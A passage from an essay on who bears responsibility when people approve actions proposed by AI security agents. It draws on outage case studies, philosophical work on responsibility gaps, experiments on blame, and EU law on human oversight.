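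The rule had passed an automatic check. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm while rules accepted anything in the 21st field, because Falcon then never looked for the missing value. Every test, including a stress test in March, had used such a rule, and the four rules of this type that CrowdStrike released in March and April also accepted anything in that field. One of the July rules was the first to require a particular value there. It passed the check because the checker was written to expect 21 values. When Falcon looked for the missing value, it read memory it should not have read and crashed Windows.

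CrowdStrike released the July rules because of the March test, its trust in the checker and the success of the earlier rules. These were real reasons for confidence, but none involved running the new rule on a computer. The company also sent the rule to all customers without trying it on a small group first.

CrowdStrike withdrew the rule at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that connected later were unaffected. According to CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, some computers kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the correction, so customers had to follow a manual procedure. Withdrawing the rule sooner would have spared more computers but would not have repaired any that had already crashed.

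Recovery therefore took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Falcon installations online on Windows was more than 97% of its pre-update level on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. This number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Both percentages include computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use on those dates must have been lower.

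### Cloudflare, November and December 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers web pages for its customers and filters out attacks. Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, meant to make the database more secure and reliable. Every five minutes, software used that database to build a file for detecting bots, or automated visitors, and sent the file to the whole network. After the change, duplicate entries pushed the file over a size limit, and the software that handles web traffic failed.

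Visitors to customers' sites saw errors by 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Staff took much longer to work out what to reverse. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so at first some files were good and some bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down too. They became confident at 13:37 that the file was the cause, stopped distributing new versions at 14:24, and had a good one in place by 14:30.

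*N* was 26 minutes and *D* about two hours, both counted from the database change. *U* was just under an hour for most traffic and about three and a half hours for full recovery. In a SOC, the same misreading could make things worse, because a team that mistakes its own faulty change for an attack may respond with more containment.

Cloudflare's customers had trouble protecting themselves during the outage because most could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. Its login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was also down. After staff replaced the file, a backlog of login attempts slowed the dashboard again until about 15:30. Full recovery took until 17:06.

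Some customers were on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. For those who had told Cloudflare to block bots, it blocked real people too. Correcting the scores would not bring back shoppers who had gone elsewhere.

The second outage happened while Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that staff introduced the main change gradually and found that an internal testing tool did not support it. They switched off the tool through another system, which updates every server within seconds. Switching it off exposed an old bug and caused errors for customers accounting for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

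Cloudflare staff had been careful with the change they knew could affect customers, but the outage came from switching off the tool, a step they thought was harmless. They followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch, which exists to disable misbehaving rules quickly. Cloudflare had never used the switch on this type of rule, which shows that an undo command can itself be untested.

This outage was much shorter. The change went out at 08:47, automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, and staff reversed the change at 09:11. Service returned a minute later because the servers could still receive new settings, unlike the computers that Falcon had crashed.

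After the two outages, Cloudflare decided to introduce configuration changes in stages and revise its emergency access procedures. It also decided to remove circular dependencies, such as the one in the dashboard login, in which staff need a system to be working before they can repair it. By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished the work that it says would have prevented both outages.

### The outages of November 2026

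A gradual release does not always reveal a fault while the change is still easy to reverse. Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, was down for almost 24 hours from 12 November 2026. A fix to the servers that route its traffic caused the outage. Microsoft had introduced the fix over several weeks from July, and ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that it caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines, which were less prone to the fault.

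On 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the same servers. Nearly 14% of them were already out of service. When some of the rest failed, other software redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, which then failed too. More than 80% stopped responding in less than two hours. Redirecting traffic is normally sensible when servers fail, but here it spread the failure.

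Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly reverse a change several months old, so engineers had to write a new update, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Waiting traffic then overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back online. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and put it back into use.

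Microsoft also increased *T* by extending the period for which Exchange Online retries message delivery from 24 to 48 hours. It later found no permanently lost business messages. ITPro lists Defender security products among the services many customers could not reach. A SOC that had just let Defender isolate the wrong computer might have been unable to release it.

Several other organisations had outages within days of Microsoft's, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (*Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*, Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, 2026). The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

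The clearest official statement that urgent patching caused one of these outages came from Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence. He told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had not come back up after patching. Organisations were hurrying to patch serious flaws that researchers using AI had found in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", which often includes patching, so both statements could be true. But Cox Media Group's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) also cites a source who told the New York Times that the network had been unstable for weeks.

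In some accounts, patching caused more of the outages. In McLaughlin (2026), *AI models are propelling rapid growth and revealing vulnerabilities*, NPR's cybersecurity correspondent attributes most of the prominent ones to planned updates, including patches for flaws that companies had often found with AI. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026), a Reuters story, more cautiously describes the causes as unclear and patching as a likely major factor. Microsoft has not said what its July fix was for, and the FAA's trouble started with a router installation. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish urgent patching as a common cause.

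### When waiting is irreversible too

If an urgent patch breaks a system, restoring the old version may let attackers in. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says the company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before the public announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to install the patch and advised organisations that could not do so to take the affected systems offline.

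Taking a system offline is safer than restoring the old version, but it stops the service. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police and the Dutch government took websites down as a precaution. The Australian Signals Directorate took down the site that carried its security guidance.

Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated. They may be right, since the attack was harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration. However, the number could also be low because many organisations had patched or gone offline, and more break-ins may still come to light.

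The analyst at 2 a.m. faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because a rejection can also become irreversible. If the activity is an attack and the analyst rejects all three actions, the attacker may copy the company's customer records, and the company cannot ensure that every copy is deleted. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions Palo Alto Networks handled, data theft began within 72 minutes, so *T* for a rejection may be little more than an hour.

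A wrong rejection is also harder to notice than a wrong approval. The owner of a wrongly isolated laptop will complain by morning, but an intruder left on it by a wrong rejection may go unnoticed for weeks. An approver who rejects an action because it might be hard to undo should ask how anyone would find out if the rejection was wrong.

Isolating the laptop is clearly better than not acting. If one person loses half an hour to a wrongful isolation and the company would lose 5,000 working hours to a completed theft, isolation is worthwhile even if only one such suspicion in a thousand is right. It also gives the analyst more time to consider the other two actions, unless the attacker has already reached other computers.

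The blocking rule is a closer decision because it would prevent only the harm that could still occur after the laptop is isolated. A badly written rule would also break ordinary software even if the attack were real, so being sure about the attack is not enough to justify sending the rule.

Companies that release security fixes face a similar choice about speed. Microsoft wants to deploy urgent fixes safely worldwide within an hour of detecting a problem, according to Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*. An earlier fix took five to six days. A faster release would leave customers exposed for less time but give Microsoft less time to notice a faulty fix before everyone had it. Even six days would have been too short to reveal the fault in the July fix, which took more than three months to appear.

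### Who approved the changes

CrowdStrike describes the tests and earlier successes it relied on, but does not say who, if anyone, approved the faulty rule or whether a person looked at it before release. Customers could choose when to install new versions of Falcon, but could not choose when to receive detection rules until CrowdStrike added that option after the incident. A customer that required a person to approve every change to its computers would still have received the faulty rule without approval.

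In Cloudflare's November outage, staff changed the database permissions, but software built and distributed the faulty file automatically. To foresee the problem, anyone approving the change would have needed to know that a query elsewhere in the company depended on the old permissions. In December, staff followed an approved procedure for using the kill switch. Cloudflare does not name an approver in either case.

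The FAA outage is different because an official publicly described what one worker did. On 13 November, a technician for the contractor L3Harris was installing a router in Arkansas after a failed attempt in October. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the technician had difficulty configuring the router but "ultimately forced it through". The router flooded the network with messages, and the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours.

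L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Bedford acknowledged that the network had a "dormant vulnerability" and that the technician had not known about a fault in the fibre-optic line. The technician could have stopped when the router would not configure properly, as in October, but had little reason to expect that continuing would ground aircraft nationwide.

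## Who is morally responsible for an approved action

Bedford's remark that the technician "forced it through" drew attention to one person, although the outage had several causes. After a bad containment, the analyst is the easiest person to single out, because their name is next to the approval in the log. Some philosophers argue that blaming the person closest to a machine's mistake is often unfair, and that there may be no one else who deserves the blame.

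### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a machine between its operator and its manufacturer. The operator has control over the machine because the manual describes what it will do. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Machines that keep learning during use don't fit this scheme, because their behaviour depends partly on what has happened to them since they left the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money, though the manufacturer could not have predicted the wait.

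*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not control what it would decide, and the commanding officer did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are not responsible for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

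Applied to an approved security action, the argument has four premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. The approver did not have that control and knowledge.
3. Neither did the developer or the managers, and blaming the software makes no sense.
4. Someone ought to answer for the harm.

Neither philosopher thought approval would solve the problem for long. Matthias considers having a human expert verify a machine's cancer diagnoses, but points out that hospitals would use the machine precisely where they had no expert. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to stop requiring approval as combat gets faster. He adds that a pilot who makes the final decision may still rely on software to tell friend from foe, which leaves open who is responsible if the software is wrong.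 An analyst who relies on an agent's account of the evidence is in a similar position.

### The disabled account

In action (b) of the 2 a.m. example, the agent mistook a backup tool for ransomware, and the analyst approved disabling the administrator's account. A warehouse system used the same account, so it could not deliver the day's orders by 5 a.m.

Most people would accept premise 1 but may disagree about how much knowledge is enough. Matthias requires knowledge of the particular facts and a free choice between suitable alternatives. The analyst could have rejected the action but did not know about the warehouse system and had no quick way to find out. The analyst could, though, have learned about the backup tool by phoning the administrator. Premise 2 is therefore true if the analyst had twenty seconds and no reason to doubt the agent, but much less convincing if the analyst had ten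 minutes and had read last week's notice about the tool.

Premise 3 depends on whether knowing how often a machine makes mistakes is enough to make someone responsible. Matthias argues that it isn't, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this guarantees nothing about a particular lift and doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But knowing the general risk is enough to make both a vendor and its customer responsible for how they deal with it. A vendor who knows that its agent confuses backups with ransomware can warn customers without knowing when it will happen, and a customer who has been warned can stop the agent from changing administrators' accounts.

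Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery. An officer who orders long-range guns to fire accepts the risk that some shells will miss, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But he stipulates that the aircraft in his example did not make a mistake, whereas the security agent misread a backup tool. That error is closer to a stray shell than to the aircraft's decision to kill prisoners.

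Premise 4 is also weaker here than in war. Sparrow argues that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Late warehouse orders don't call for anything comparable. Matthias himself describes a harm that nobody has to answer for. A technician on Earth, whose radio signals take 20 minutes to reach Mars, steers a vehicle there through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Society blames no one and shares the cost. If the disabled account had locked nurses out of patients' records during an emergency, rather than delaying warehouse orders, the patients' families could reasonably expect more than that.

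### Replies to the argument

Even if nobody could have predicted this particular mistake, someone decided to let an agent propose disabling accounts. Under the tracing condition, responsibility may lie in that earlier decision. This reply works well for foreseeable kinds of error, and Thurner and colleagues had already heard from a SOC manager whose model kept flagging backups. It works less well if the agent fails in a completely new way after a careful decision to use it.

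Someone could also volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that computing professionals are obliged to take responsibility for the systems they design, although they may not be to blame for the harm those systems cause.

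Sparrow's worry about punishing people for things they could not control still applies, so it matters who volunteers to take responsibility and how freely they do so. A head of security who publicly accepts responsibility for the agent's containments can also restrict what it does, but a night analyst whose contract assigns them responsibility for every approval lacks the standing and power to do that, and may have signed because they needed the job.

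Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the difficulty is too much responsibility rather than too little. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to walk away and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and it was not enough. According to Kiener, people are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

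Several people can meet this condition at once. In Kiener's example, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the fog seems to clear, and Dan fits tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they did. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility does not divide it. Similarly, the vendor, the managers and the analyst could all be answerable to the warehouse. Kiener sees a dilemma here, since it is impractical to hold everyone answerable and unjust to pick out a few. If one of them volunteers to be held answerable, the others can do so without choosing arbitrarily.

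Someone who thinks the gap concerns blame could accept all of this and still see a gap. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer to those they have harmed, it is unclear why anyone would also need to blame them, unless the answers reveal a fault. That is plausible when the harm is late orders, but less so when someone has died, because relatives may want more than an explanation.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create one. Peter Königs accepts that gaps can occur but sees little reason for concern, because anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is still blameworthy. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition and that nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous machine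 will do. Champagne uses "autonomous" in a strict sense, close to having free will, and believes nobody has built such a machine yet. A security agent that works towards a company's goals with the company's permissions doesn't meet that standard, so Königs's argument is stronger in the case of the disabled account.

A responsibility gap can remain even when everyone has been careful. Suppose the vendor had tested the agent and disclosed its weaknesses, the company had restricted it sensibly, and the analyst had phoned the administrator but got no reply. Then nobody would deserve blame for the late orders. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They agree that some such gaps are acceptable, but point out that engineers have settled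 standards of care for bridges, while people disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias and Sparrow described only one of four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain to each other why they acted as they did. An analyst who can only repeat the agent's paragraph to the administrator is an example.
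- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot explain a decision to citizens. This could happen if a city's SOC disabled an account that ran welfare payments and the vendor refused to disclose how its agent worked.
- **Active responsibility:** people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the head of security accepts the blame for the disabled account, the warehouse staff know whom to complain to, but the analyst still can't explain the decision. The next analyst may still assume that engineers have checked which systems depend on an account. This is a gap in active responsibility, which the company can close before anything goes wrong.

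Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that large bureaucracies and companies had such gaps long before machine learning, because so many people contribute to each decision. A company could therefore have the same gaps with a fixed playbook as with an AI agent.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually blame someone for a serious accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

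One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the lost water because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

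The operators at Three Mile Island could not directly read the water level they needed to know. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

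The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, told workers to cut corners on valve tests and kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe. An analyst who approves disabling an account may be in a similar position, able to approve or reject the action but relying on misleading information.

Elish does not claim that operators always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months on the causes and had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The operators also had no sign of a malfunction apart from patients' reports of pain. Analysts are more exposed to blame, since a manager can look up who approved an action within minutes and see that the same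 person could have rejected it.

Elish's cases show that this pattern occurs, but not how often. She chose well-known accidents and studied news coverage and official reports, so her cases can't show whether most people would blame the operator.

### Experiments on blame

Experiments that ask people to assign blame give mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises two studies of driving. In the first, by Awad and colleagues, a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, and participants blamed the automated driver less than the human. In the second, by Franklin and colleagues, participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The first study is closer to the case of a wrongly approved action, in which the agent makes a mistake and a person fails to stop it.

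An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests the opposite. In one version of a story, an AI system told a person to make money, and the person decided to do so by hacking banks. Another version reversed the roles. Each participant judged both the person and the AI system. Participants gave more blame to whichever did the hacking, and also rated it as more of a cause and better able to foresee the harm. A security agent likewise chooses an action and carries it out, so people might blame it more than the analyst who approved the action. But nobody in the story had to approve the hacking first, and adding an approver could change the result.

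*Don't blame me* tested something closer to an approval step, although it measured how responsible overseers felt rather than how much others blamed them. The 274 participants each watched ten videos of drone flights. When a flight ran into trouble, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but software greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. On the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

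Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the groups with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ clearly from one another. Although participants with one action felt less responsible, they did not hold the developer clearly more responsible, and ratings of the developer did not differ clearly between the other groups either.

Participants given only one action could still reject it, just as an analyst can reject an agent's only proposal, but they did so in only about 3% of decisions, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A reject button may therefore not be enough to make analysts feel responsible. An agent could offer two reasonable options, such as disabling the account or only ending its current session. The experiment suggests this would help, but its participants were not experts and no real drone was at risk.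 The researchers also warn against adding false choices just to make overseers feel responsible.

### What each person could have known and changed

A fairer way to assign blame for the disabled account is to ask what each person could have found out and what they could have done about it. A person's name in a log, or their feeling of responsibility, is not enough to show that they deserve blame.

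| Role | Could have known | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst on shift | That the administrator was installing a backup tool, if there was time to phone | Whether the agent disabled this account tonight |
| Manager who set the approval rule | Which systems logged in under administrators' accounts, and how quickly analysts approved requests | Which accounts the agent could disable, and what the approval screen showed |
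| Executive who set staffing | How many requests one analyst had to handle at night | The number of analysts, or the amount of work the company gave them |
| Vendor | How often the agent mistook backup tools for ransomware across its customers | The agent itself, its warnings and its default settings |

The analyst had the best chance of catching this mistake but the least time to do it. The manager had months to find out about the warehouse system and could have protected it with a simple exception. If nobody ever asked which systems used administrators' accounts, the manager probably deserves more blame than the analyst. The analyst bears more of the blame if the manager put a warning about the warehouse system on the approval screen and the analyst ignored it.

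The executive's responsibility depends on what others reported. An executive who knew that one analyst faced 200 requests a night, and refused to hire a second analyst or reduce the number of requests, accepted that nobody would check most of them properly. If the manager reported only that the analyst cleared the queue every night, the executive had less reason to worry but could still have asked how one person managed it.

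A vendor may be the only one who can see that many customers have the same trouble with backups. If it hides this, the others decide with worse information, and much of the blame belongs to the vendor. If it gives a clear warning, and not just a sentence deep in the manual, more responsibility moves to the manager. Sparrow similarly argues that buyers who know a weapon's limitations take on the risk of using it.

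### Knowingly rubber-stamping

Suppose the analyst was ordered to clear 200 requests by morning and knowingly approved disabling the account without reading anything. The analyst could not have checked every request, and rejecting the unchecked ones might have let an attacker through.

This analyst is not to blame for failing to check all 200, but could have chosen which ones to check. Skimming the laptop isolations to make time for administrators' accounts is a sensible use of limited attention, but clicking through everything at the same speed is careless. Even then, the carelessness may not have caused the late orders. If the screen showed neither the backup tool nor the warehouse, a careful analyst might also have approved the action.

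The analyst also knew that the approvals were not real checks, which others may not have known. A manager who sees 200 approvals may believe that a person assessed 200 actions, and so give the agent more freedom. Telling the manager would have been much easier than rejecting the requests, so an analyst who said nothing for months deserves some blame. If the analyst did speak up and the manager changed nothing, most of the blame passes to the manager.

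Fear can reduce the analyst's blame further. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a gap in active responsibility in which soldiers know the law but use an AI weapon illegally because they lack training or have not learned to resist pressure from their superiors. An analyst who expects to lose their job for complaining has a partial excuse, and whoever created that expectation shares the blame.

In the earlier case, the software acts after sixty seconds whatever the analyst does. Suppose the analyst clicked "approve" after twenty. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the analyst was not morally responsible. Kiener's account implies that the analyst is still answerable, because the click caused the action before the timer ran out. Both accounts can be right, since Kiener's answerability does not require fault. The analyst would owe the warehouse an honest explanation, including that nobody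 had read the request and that rejecting it would have changed nothing.

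## What law and official guidance require of approvers and their employers

An analyst can owe the warehouse an honest explanation but no compensation. Legal duties depend on the country, the industry and what the software does. The EU's AI Act has detailed provisions on human oversight, but it probably doesn't cover most security agents. The laws that do apply to a SOC mainly impose duties on employers and directors, and contain little about the person who clicks "approve".

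### Article 14 and the design of the system

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. This duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

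- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Much of this matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer. Being able to understand the system and interpret its output gives the overseer epistemic access, and being able to override and stop it gives them causal power. An agent that disables an account after sixty seconds, even if the analyst has clicked "reject", would fail the fourth requirement.

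Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve actions in advance, and having someone who monitors the system and can intervene may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in CCTV footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although some police and border uses are exempt.

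The requirement on automation bias is weak because it concerns approvers' awareness of the bias rather than their performance. Bono's analysts knew how often the agent's verdicts were right and still missed nearly half of the attacks it had mislabelled. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also identifies problems with enforcing the requirement. An inspector can check that a manual warns about automation bias, but can hardly check whether an analyst had the warning in mind when reviewing a verdict.

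### Article 26 and the employer

The deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a high-risk system, decides how many people oversee the system and how much time they have. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer that left one analyst with 200 requests a night and punished delays would have trouble showing that it had provided that support.

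Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, they must suspend its use and tell the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (Annex I).

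According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), listed systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. A security vendor may replace the language model behind its agent several times before then, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as a significant design change.

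### Whether a security agent is high-risk

Annex III includes safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) repeat this exclusion and add that a safety component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Its operator must also be an organisation that a member state has identified as critical.

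The excluded examples include an AI honeypot, a decoy for attackers, that neutralises threats in real time, so a security tool can take action and still fall outside the category. The agent in the 2 a.m. example almost certainly falls outside it too, because the company runs a warehouse.

An agent that can disconnect the computers controlling a power grid is a harder case, because it has a cybersecurity purpose but a mistake could cut off electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples, classifies a tool that monitors grid networks for attacks as not high-risk. That tool alerts staff and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent with permission to disconnect those systems is not independent in this way.

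The July 2026 amendments make this case less certain. Under them, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) were published in May, before the amendments became law. They also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that gives an agent this power would be unwise to rely on the exclusion alone.

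A security tool could also be high-risk as part of a regulated product, such as radio equipment or a rail system. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) reports that the draft guidelines list AI used for cybersecurity as potentially covered in this way. The July amendments have since narrowed this route by excluding products that need an outside safety assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety.

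Tools that watch employees may fall under the rules on work. The European Commission's *Employment* warns that AI used to monitor performance and behaviour may undermine privacy and data protection. Software that scores staff as possible insider threats could come close to this category if the employer also used the scores to manage those staff. Adding an approver might not keep the software out of the category. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says that recruitment tools are generally high-risk if they materially influence access to jobs, even when a person makes the final decision.

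One duty in the Act already applies to ordinary security agents. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. Since July the Act has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. An employer who gives no training to analysts who use an agent is probably in breach, but a short course may be enough to comply.

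### Directors' duties under NIS2 and DORA

Two other EU laws regulate cybersecurity itself. NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through each country's own legislation. It mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Under Article 20, their directors must approve measures for managing cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. Countries must also make it possible to hold directors liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

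Under NIS2, directors approve the policy that a SOC follows. The directive does not require them, or anyone else, to approve each containment. The policy might let an agent isolate laptops by itself, but directors who did not know that the agent could also disable administrators' accounts would struggle to show that they had overseen it.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, has applied to banks, insurers and many other financial firms since January 2025. Article 5 makes the management body ultimately responsible for technology risk. Article 9 mentions automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack, so a bank may use them. The same article requires firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their systems, including changes to security settings.

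These two provisions can conflict during an attack. Isolating a laptop is close to the automated mechanism that DORA describes, whereas a new blocking rule for 40,000 computers looks more like a change that needs testing and approval. DORA's supporting rules let firms make emergency changes under adequate safeguards and assess and approve them afterwards. They also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or carry it out. An analyst who has only the agent's own explanation to rely on may formally satisfy that rule without providing much of an independent check.

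### When courts treat a human decision as symbolic

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Companies can make such decisions in some circumstances, for example if a contract makes them necessary, but they must then let the person affected contest the decision and ask for human intervention. Because the restriction applies only to solely automated decisions, European courts have had to decide whether a person really took part.

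In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees in its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court in effect placed the burden of proof on Uber, and held that the company had not shown that the employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and had told the court little about the employees' knowledge and qualifications.

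The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

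A SOC could face the same argument if an agent scores a customer's account as fraudulent and analysts almost always close it. The approval rate alone would not settle that argument. Better evidence would be that analysts checked information the agent did not have and sometimes reached a different conclusion, as they did in the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied.

Article 22 would not protect most people affected by the 2 a.m. actions, because losing a laptop or an administrator's account for a few hours is unlikely to be as significant as being refused a loan. Closing a driver's account is different because it takes away their income. Reviewers therefore face the most legal scrutiny when software shuts someone out for a long time, and hardly any when it causes a short outage, even an expensive one.

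### Personal and company liability

Two American cases worried security executives, but neither concerned a mistaken containment. In October 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former head of security, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. Attackers had copied data on 57 million users and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the attackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Sullivan received probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

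In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. Russian state hackers had used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' networks. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024 but allowed those about a security statement on the company's website to proceed. The commission dropped the case in November 2025.

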